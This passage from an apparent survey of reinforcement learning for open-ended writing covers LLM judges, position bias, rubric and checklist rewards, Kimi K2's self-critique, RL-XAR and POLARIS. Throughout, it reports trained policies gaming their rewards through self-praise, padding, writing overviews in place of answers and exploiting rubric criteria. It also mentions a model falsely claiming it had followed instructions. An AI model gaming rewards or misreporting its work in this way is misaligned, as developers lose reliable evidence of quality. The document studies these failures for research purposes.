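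The policy writes six responses to each prompt. Each response is compared with another drawn at random from the group and earns 2 for a win or −2 for a loss. Since every response gets its own draw, one unrepresentative reference can't distort the whole group's scores. A response also loses 5 points if the policy plans before a short piece or doesn't plan before a long one. Separately, it loses up to 5 points if its length is unsuitable.

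Planning at the wrong time therefore lowers the reward by 5 points, while losing a comparison instead of winning it lowers the reward by 4. This trains the policy quite directly to tell when to plan, though Wei and colleagues describe that ability as emergent. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's WritingBench score from 77.1 to 82.4, and the share of its greetings rated excellent from 68.0% to 93.6%. Given how WritingBench's critic scored gibberish, a blind comparison by readers would be much better evidence.

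### The price of a comparison

The number of judge calls depends on what the algorithm compares:

| Calls per prompt | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One score each | 8 | 16 |
| One shared reference (BRPO) | 7 | 15 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 128 |

Taking eight votes per comparison multiplies these numbers by eight, so eight rollouts and eight anchors need 512 calls, each of which may involve a page of reasoning. With eight rollouts, anchors save calls only if there are three or fewer, though Wang and colleagues present them as the more efficient option. Their anchor runs did finish sooner, which they attribute to preparing the anchors in advance. *RankBuffer* saves calls by storing earlier responses to the same prompt in order of quality. The judge places each new response in that order with a single call, then ranks only the new responses that land in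 the same place. This used less than half as many judge tokens as RRC's all-pairs version.

Judges can also favour a text because of its position. In Jia and colleagues' warm-start data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. A judge that picked the first text automatically in 20% of pairs and judged the rest correctly would also pick the first text 60% of the time overall, and 10% of its verdicts would be wrong. Wang and colleagues show the texts in random order, which stops the bias from favouring any particular response, but the errors remain as noise.

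Raychev and colleagues had the judge read each pair in both orders and discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts. For the imaginary judge, this would remove every error, but it would also discard a fifth of the pairs and double the number of calls. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses the same check and gives the largest reward to the shortest winner, to discourage padding.

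Training can reduce position bias in the judge itself. After its warm start, Jia and colleagues' judge favoured the second text, but reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders brought the rate at which it chose that text back to about 50%. Rewarding consistency directly is harder. Raychev and colleagues gave correct verdicts an extra point when most of the judge's attempts were right in both orders. Because this bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, GRPO cancelled its effect when dividing by the standard deviation.

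The result of a comparison also depends on the reference. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 language models by comparing them all with one reference model, then repeated this with each model as the reference. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst reference. It beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, and those wins gave no information about how the others ranked. Models of middling strength worked best.

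During training, QUEST compared its policy's reports with those of a stronger teacher model, but the policy lost nearly every time and the reward became useless. BRPO avoids this by taking the reference from the policy's own group of rollouts and dropping prompts with lopsided results. With 16 rollouts, it keeps a prompt only if between 4 and 12 of them beat the reference. But the reward measures only whether a story beat its reference, so the best of 16 dull stories still earns a full reward.

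Jia and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about whether references should change during training. Jia and colleagues considered reusing the best response from an earlier round, but found that an improving policy soon surpasses it. Wang and colleagues object to taking references from the current policy, because the same story then gets a lower reward as the references improve. The closest thing to a test is in *RankBuffer*, where updating the stored responses raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 when the first ones came from an existing dataset, but lowered it from 56.5 to 55.3 when they came from the policy itself. Fixed references probably suit short runs like Wang and colleagues', but a policy trained for much longer would eventually beat them all.

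## Scoring against written criteria in Kimi K2 and related systems

A comparison can show that one story is better than another, but the better story may still be dull. Written criteria set a standard that doesn't depend on the other story. A developer can also read the criteria and change a line without collecting thousands of new votes. Jia and colleagues' judge generated criteria for each pair of texts while judging them, but in most of the systems below, people or language models write the criteria in advance.

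### Kimi K2's self-critique

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used both comparisons and written criteria to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that came out in July 2025. In mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, K2 earned verifiable rewards. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 graded its own work:

1. K2 writes several responses to a prompt.
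2. K2 then acts as a critic. It compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. Training makes the higher-ranked responses more probable.
4. Meanwhile, the critic keeps learning from K2's current responses to prompts with verifiable rewards.

The critic was first trained on public and in-house preference data. The fourth step is meant to keep it accurate as the policy changes. Moonshot knows which solutions to a mathematics problem are right, so it can correct the critic when it ranks a wrong one higher, and it expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. This could work if the critic's usual mistake is to rank confident nonsense too highly. But knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem is little help in choosing between two poems, and Moonshot gives no figures for the critic's accuracy on writing with and without this step.

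The core rubrics describe general values: short, relevant answers, natural conversation, and a grounded tone without flattery or remarks about how odd the question is. The prescriptive rubrics are prohibitions aimed at reward hacking. Moonshot has published two of them, which bar responses from opening with praise such as "Good question!" and from explaining why they are good or how well they meet the request. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics are mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against its own judgement when it ranks responses.

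The second prohibition targets the self-praise that Bhaskar et al. and Jia et al. found in their trained models. Moonshot could prohibit it with one sentence in the written criteria, whereas a scalar reward model would have to be retrained on new preference pairs to score such passages lower.

Moonshot admits that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous. It attributes this to core rubrics that reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a choice, and to prescriptive rules that discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong". If someone asks which of two job offers to accept but leaves out the salaries, the best answer is probably a hedged one, and the rubrics could lower its ranking.

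The rewards then enter this objective:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r(x, y) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2\right]$$

Here r̄ is the average reward of the responses to the prompt, π is the policy under training, π_old is the version that wrote the responses, and a larger τ makes the change in the policy smaller. The bracket is zero when the new probability equals the old one times exp((r − r̄)/τ). With τ = 1, a response that scores half a point above the average should become 65% more probable, and a response that scores half a point below it should become 39% less probable.

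Unlike GRPO, this objective doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a group with nearly equal scores barely changes the policy. It's unclear whether K2 benefits from this on writing tasks, because Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts the critic's ranking into the reward r. If it converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards, four nearly identical stories still get quite different scores.

Moonshot limited padding by setting a maximum length for each type of task and cutting off and penalising responses that exceeded it. It also made K2's choice of words more random early in training, so that the model would try more kinds of story, and less random later.

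K2's creative writing results were very good for mid-2025. The table gives win rates on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2. None of the models used extended reasoning before answering.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 59.3% | 39.9% |
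| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 51.6% |

A language model graded these responses, but people liked K2 too. After more than 3,000 blind votes on Chatbot Arena, it ranked fifth overall and first among open models. On Moonshot's own Chinese test, it beat ChatGPT-4o on 65.4% of prompts and lost on 17.0%. It also scored 89.8 on IFEval, the highest of the seven models that Moonshot compared, so a model can chat well and still follow exact instructions. K2's training included separate rewards for following instructions, with an extra check to catch the model falsely claiming that it had followed them.

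None of this isolates the effect of the rubrics. K2 also had extensive pre-training and was trained on a large set of example responses, and Moonshot doesn't report a version trained without the self-critique reward.

Another trillion-parameter open model, described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), similarly uses a Group Arena Reward for subjective tasks and supplements it with RubriX, a set of rubrics covering different domains. The system that computes the rewards can handle 40,000 requests at once, including code tests and calls to judge models. Computing rewards in parallel with the rest of training saves up to 30% of the time.

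### Turning a rubric into a number

A rubric can also score a single response without any comparison. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight of criterion j is w_j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The rubric gives 5 points for listing the dates without heating, 3 for asking for a repair by a particular day, and 2 for staying polite. A polite letter that lists the dates but sets no deadline scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

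Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO. One version used the fixed-weight formula, and another gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, which they attributed to fixed weights being brittle. A generic rubric, with the same criteria for every prompt, did worse than either.

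In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
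| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

The first and third rows are the most relevant to creative writing, because a story has no reference answer. The rubric added about eight points there. However, HealthBench also grades responses against rubrics, so training on rubrics prepared the policy for this kind of test. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini also judged the responses during both training and evaluation. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, is better evidence because those questions have an answer key, though the relative gain over training on scores given without a rubric was only 7%.

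### Rubric anchors

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to writing and emotional conversation. The team at Ant Group assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people, some by language models and some by both. They trained on just over 5,000 examples, keeping prompts on which the starting model scored neither very well nor very badly.

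"Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors" describes training Qwen3-30B-A3B in two stages, first on following instructions and then on creative and social tasks, because mixing the two kinds of task had often lowered overall performance.

| Benchmark | Before | After | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 | 74.1 |
| Judgemark v2 (judging writing) | 56.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 |
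| EQ-Bench 3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.4 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| Average of seven | 65.3 | 70.5 | 68.1 |

The average includes two more tests of following instructions, Collie and IFScale, on which the model gained 4.5 and 6.1 points. Huang and colleagues highlight the average gain of 5.2 points, but it falls to 3.9 without Judgemark, which measures how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes. The model gained just over four points on each of the two writing benchmarks. That is a respectable result from 5,000 examples on a model that was already good, although language models graded both benchmarks.

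Some of the rubrics prescribe a style. One, called "Plain Narrative", requires short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and treats any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. Huang and colleagues illustrate their control over style with the trained model's answer to a question about when it had felt most alive. The answer is titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and opens with an alpine wind that stops whispering, neither of which seems plain. Even a rubric that describes a style well depends on a judge that can recognise that style.

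The policy also learned to exploit particular criteria, especially in early runs that trained only a few abilities. Huang and colleagues examined rollouts with suspiciously high rewards, classified the exploits, and wrote a defence rubric against them. In later runs, failing a critical check in this rubric could cancel the rewards from all other criteria. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer.

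The defence rubric comes from earlier runs, so it may not cover a trick that first appears later. The penalties in Baldo and colleagues' Dynalize, by contrast, change during training.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) argues that written criteria are a better training signal than reward models. For each instruction, the method first generates several responses of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads them and lists the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. The paper applies this method to 130,000 instructions from WildChat.

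The same large model then scores two new responses on each question from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores each time to reduce noise. For questions that code can check, such as whether the text contains three commas, a program provides a second score. The 40% of pairs whose scores differ most on at least one question become preference pairs for DPO. The comparison below uses Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and the same training method throughout. InFoBench, like IFEval, tests whether responses meet the conditions in an instruction.

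| Source of the preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model (27 billion parameters) | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| The same large judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| The same large judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for checklists because they use the same judge. Training with a checklist raised the InFoBench score by six points, while training without one lowered it by two. Checklists also raised the win rate on the original Arena-Hard by about three points.

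The title claims too much, though, because training with the Skywork reward model beat training with checklists by a large margin on AlpacaEval, as the paper acknowledges. A checklist taken from the instruction measures whether the response did what the user asked, but preference for one adequate answer over another often depends on things the user never mentioned. Bhaskar and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained with a Skywork model, which brought large gains in chat and a steep fall on IFEval. Neither result settles which reward is better for fiction, where the instruction may be a single sentence.

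The method also led to reward hacking. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response, which could apparently satisfy many of the questions. The fix was to add a maximum-weight item to every checklist requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone.

Rubrics did better against scalar reward models in *Open Rubric System* (2026). Its judge adapts a set of general principles to each pair of responses before comparing them. It averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks of agreement with human preferences, against 84.3 for the strongest open scalar model. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge using the system also beat a trained scalar model of the same size by 5.0 points. The paper also reports gains in reinforcement learning, which matters because accurate judges have often provided poor training signals.

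### When the judge gives credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways rubric training can fail. The judge may mark a criterion as met when the response doesn't meet it, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To study the first, they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' verdicts. On responses from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

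At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent new gains were false. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge improved until the end.

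The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted text that only shared the criterion's broad topic. All three could easily occur in judging fiction. For example, if a rubric asks for an ending that is surprising and follows from earlier events, a judge may give credit for the surprise alone.

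The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a better judge reduces a general weakness of rubric grading without removing it. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and cheap judges have probably improved since, but many of the published gains from rubrics, including those of Gunjal and colleagues, come from training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

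Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs only the policy itself. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. They then measure how much less probable it finds those responses when the rubric isn't there:

$$\Delta = \text{average per token of} \;\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

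Δ rises towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In each of the four runs, Δ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer could therefore stop training when Δ stops rising. However, this test can only show that the policy has stopped learning the rubric, not whether the rubric describes quality well.

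### When the rubric leaves something out

A bad rubric can do a lot of damage even with a good judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those from the model before training. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. Its overall quality fell by 1.02. Its responses had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

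A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward additions. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy's rate of meeting the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its rate on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric.

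The explanation seems arithmetically right to me, because an extra paragraph can earn points under nine-tenths of the rubric and lose them only under the remaining tenth.

The imbalance is probably worse for stories. A rubric can ask for a twist, a flawed hero and the smell of rain, but nobody can list all the ways a story with them might still be boring. Moonshot's prohibitions reduce the imbalance, but only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

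### Changing the criteria during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At every training step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. They scored all 16 rollouts for a prompt against the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a summary to seem well organised, then adds nothing to the score in many of the steps.

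GPT-4o-mini was again the judge during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table shows Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

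Across three model sizes, two subjects and two dropout rates, scores late in training were higher with dropout in eleven of twelve comparisons and equal in the other. But dropout mostly slowed the decline rather than preventing it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout, so dropout, like Dynalize, is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

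It is also not obvious why dropout works. On average, it changes only the scale of the relative rewards, and it mainly adds noise to the advantage of any response that depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of leaving criteria out at random. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, so that the whole requirement disappears half the time. This improved the scores further.

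The researchers in these experiments didn't know in advance which flaws the policy would find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead plant known biases in the judge, much as Bhaskar and colleagues did with the word "absolutely". They can then identify when hacking begins and test an automated agent that looks for that point in the training logs.

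### Judges that hardly react to the response

Rubric grading assumes that the verdict depends on the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance, and some of its scores were above 0.8 even after corrections for how often each verdict occurred.

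This isn't damning by itself, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Almost any reply to a patient will be polite, but few will name the correct dose. Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested the judge more directly with pairs of responses, one written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the response the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

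The judge was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, and another small model wrote the altered responses and criteria. Some pairs may not have been true opposites, despite manual checks. The test used a single small judge, so it can't show that model capacity isn't the problem, as Bagaria and colleagues claim. The strong judge's 92% agreement with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel suggests that larger models do considerably better.

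In GRPO, a judge that ignores the response would make a criterion useless, but it would not reward the wrong behavior. If every rollout passes the criterion, each gets the same points, and subtracting the group's average removes them. The remaining criteria decide the ranking, so a rubric with twenty items may in practice have only four or five that affect it.

### Writing better rubrics automatically

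Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to remove such useless items and fill the gaps before training starts. A language model drafts five rubrics for a prompt, and the pipeline tests each criterion on sample responses from a stronger and a weaker model. It measures

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

If the stronger model meets a criterion 80% of the time and the weaker one 30%, e is 0.5. The pipeline keeps the draft with the highest average, then adds missing criteria. A model writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might not penalize, a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists their defects, and the defects become new criteria. A final step removes any criterion with e below −0.1 and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

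A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench when trained on these rubrics than when trained on rubrics from the best rival method. Searching for defects is a sensible way to address the shortage of negative criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

The assumption that the stronger model's responses are better is usually safe for medical advice but less safe for fiction. A criterion for stories could get a high e because it describes a mannerism of the stronger model, and training would then spread that mannerism.

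## Learning the criteria from expert writing

Comparing a strong model with a weak one can't reveal much about good prose if both write badly. Researchers at Meta instead use human experts as the standard. They removed one section from each of a set of published computer science papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. Language-model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the project. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both writers and judges, and the judges read each pair in both orders.

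Rubrics made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each missing section, the replacement scored higher than the expert's version every time. Those rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should convey. A model that summarized the whole paper in the introduction met most of them, while the expert lost points for deliberately leaving details out. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics had the same bias towards added content.

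A judge's bias toward AI text does harm in GRPO because the qualities it rewards vary between rollouts. A uniform bonus for AI text would do no harm, since every rollout would get it. Suppose a policy writes 16 conclusions for a paper. Some repeat the paper's methods and main numbers, while others discuss only what follows from them. If the judge scores the repetitive ones higher, training makes them more probable, and the policy moves further from how the expert wrote.

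### How widespread the preference is

Language-model judges also favour AI text in fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language-model judge rate 100 Reddit stories and 100 stories by language models on 11 qualities. People saw little difference, clearly favouring the AI stories only on authenticity and elaboration, while the judge favoured them on all 11. The judge also gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities, and identical scores like these would be useless as a reward in GRPO.

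Using a judge from a different company may not remove the bias toward AI-written text. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models chose AI-written descriptions of products and papers more often than people did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed those results and found that the models shared this preference, with no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

Evidence from peer review is mixed on whether AI reviewers favor AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI-written papers beat human ones in 66% of comparisons by AI reviewers and lost in 26%. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews did not especially favor papers written with AI help. But nearly every paper got a 6 or 7 in those reviews, so a preference would have been hard to detect.

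General readers, like models, often favor AI prose, as Chakrabarty and colleagues found, so choosing experts as the standard is partly a decision about whose taste should count.

### Rewriting the rubrics until the expert wins

Meta's method is called reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics, or RL-XAR. It needs no new ratings, because it assumes that the expert's text is better:

1. The researchers split expert texts into a context and the passage that belongs there.
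2. The current model writes a rival passage from the same context.
3. A search looks for rubrics that score the expert's passage as far above the model's as possible.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model against those rubrics.
5. The process returns to step 2 with the trained model, and stops when the search can no longer find a gap.

Step 3 doesn't change any model's weights. It rewrites a set of instructions, which tell a language model how to draft four to six weighted criteria for a given context. The quantity to maximise is

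$$\text{gap} = \text{average of} \; \big[\,\text{score(expert passage)} - \text{score(model passage)}\,\big]$$

In each round, an optimiser model (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6) reads the current instructions, the scores and the judge's brief reasons for them, then revises the instructions. Its prompt calls for reasons based on the quality of the writing, not superficial signs of who wrote it. The optimiser never receives the passages, which should make it harder to build a rule around one author's favourite word.

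In a first trial, the team used four sections from each of eight papers and checked the results on five other papers. On those five, the gap between the experts' average score and the model's began at −4.2, turned positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. Most of the change came from the model's score, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The new criteria penalised material that belonged elsewhere in the paper and counted leaving things out as good judgement.

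Meta learned rubrics from expert writing to correct language models' taste, but it defined "expert" differently for each of the three kinds of writing it tried. The stories came from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and the Wikipedia articles had passed the site's own quality reviews. For the papers, however, the team relied on a language model's judgment, taking the 13 whose writing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rated highest out of 400.

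The loop resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older method used mainly to generate images. In a GAN, one network, the discriminator, learns to tell real examples from generated ones. Another, the generator, learns to produce examples that the discriminator mistakes for real, until the discriminator can do no better than guess. In RL-XAR, the rubric search acts as the discriminator and the policy acts as the generator. Unlike with a GAN, a person can read the rubrics and see what they penalise. Also, a GAN's generator is trained to match the real examples, whereas a policy can score higher than the expert on a rubric.

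### What the training achieved

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They completed two rounds of training, then learned a third set of rubrics that they used only for testing. GPT-5.6 assigned the scores below, which are scaled so that the human experts score 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
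|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| + one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| + two rounds of training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The last column is the best evidence, because the policy never trained on those rubrics. Two rounds raised its score there from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5. One round wasn't enough. In the second row, the policy improved greatly on the rubrics it trained on, but got much worse on the second set and didn't change on the third, which looks like ordinary reward hacking.

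In the second column, however, eight of the ten models Meta tested, including the untrained Qwen, scored above the human experts on those rubrics. Rubrics that identify one model's faults can evidently miss the faults of other models.

For fiction, the policy read about 2,500 words of a public-domain novel and wrote the next 300 or so. One round of training raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. On Wikipedia sections, the same method raised the score from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. The team attributes this partly to the training judge, which may have been too weak to recognise a good article.

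In a blind comparison, members of the team also preferred the trained Qwen model to the untrained one on 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and on 19 of 20 story continuations. Margins this large are very unlikely to be luck, but the judges had designed the method and knew which faults its rubrics penalised, so they could probably often guess which model had written a text. They didn't compare the trained model with a frontier model or with the expert originals.

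These 38 judgements are the only human evidence behind a post in which Meta's Jason Weston claimed to have "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown noted at the end of September 2026 that nobody outside Meta had tested the method. The claim would also be hard to check because, as Shaib and colleagues point out, slop has no agreed definition.

### Human stories inside the training group

In RL-XAR, expert text shapes the rubrics, but the policy isn't trained to reproduce it. *POLARIS* uses expert text more directly. It trains its policy, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,388 prompts, each reverse-engineered from a published short story of up to 4,000 words. For each prompt, the policy writes five stories, and *POLARIS* adds the published one to the group as a sixth.

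Gemini 3 Flash scores all six against one fixed rubric. Six strengths, such as pacing and voice, can add up to 100 points, and ten faults can deduct up to 151. This sensibly corrects rubrics that mostly reward additions. The team found some of the faults by comparing AI stories with human ones, doing by hand part of what RL-XAR's search does automatically.

The published story's advantage is

$$A^* = \alpha \times \frac{r^* - \text{average reward of the five rollouts}}{\text{standard deviation of the five rollouts}}$$

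where r* is its own reward and α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the rollouts score 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the published story scores 0.70. The best rollout gets an advantage of 1.41 and the published story gets 1.13, so the update makes both more probable. If the rollouts' scores bunch together, the standard deviation shrinks and the published story's advantage grows. This gives the policy something to learn from when its own stories are all about equally good.

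The method only works if the judge scores the published story above the policy's own stories. If the policy's stories score higher, the published story has a negative advantage and training makes it less probable. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, human stories averaged 68.7 on the rubric and GPT-5.4's own stories 72.4. Human anchors are therefore better suited to a small model with a lot of room to improve than to a frontier model whose writing the judge already overrates.

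The table shows GPT-5.4's grades for the policy and three ways of training it. The first two columns use the training rubric, on which a bad story can score below zero.

| | Training rubric, all lengths | Training rubric, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform | EQ-Bench Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 | 59.2 |
| + fine-tuning on the stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
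| + GRPO, no human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| + GRPO with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

Most of the gain came from GRPO with the rubric. Adding human stories contributed only 2.4 of the 33.6 points in the first column. With one run of each kind, even that could be due to chance. The stories had a larger effect on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, two to three times the length of the longest training stories. Fine-tuning on the same stories worked very badly, as it did for Gurung and Lapata's chapters. The fine-tuned model wrote more than twice the requested length on average.

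Two freelancers with copy-editing or writing experience rated stories and other pieces for 20 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. With ties counted as half a win, POLARIS beat the original model in 67.5% of comparisons and was level with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, at 51.2%. This evidence is more independent than Meta's, though the study is small. It supports the recipe as a whole, but it can't show whether the human stories helped, because the freelancers didn't rate the version trained without them. The freelancers also found POLARIS's language overloaded and its details sometimes contradictory, even though the rubric penalises both faults.

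Another drawback of training on whole stories is that the model memorizes some of them. When the researchers gave it the reasoning trace from training and the opening of a story, it reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6% to 7% of trials. Given only the prompt, it never reproduced a passage of even 20 tokens in 500 trials, so users are unlikely to see it recite the stories.

### Quality or signs of human authorship

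A rubric that distinguishes expert writing from a model's may reward better writing or only different writing. Meta's learned instructions appear to do both. They penalise a conclusion that introduces new claims, which seems right. But they also rule out exact results in an abstract, and many good abstracts give their main result as a number.

Meta tested this by comparing GPT-5.6's writing with human papers of varying quality. The learned rubrics scored the best-written papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6, the middling ones 0.95 above and the worst ones 0.37 above. The three gaps should be about equal if the rubrics detected only human authorship, so the rubrics do seem to measure some kind of quality. However, the team's quality ratings for the papers came from Muse Spark, so the result may show only that two automatic measures agree. Even the worst-written papers scored above GPT-5.6, which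 is also a little suspicious.

The style of the trained model's fiction is stronger evidence of a problem:

| Story continuations | Human | Qwen before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

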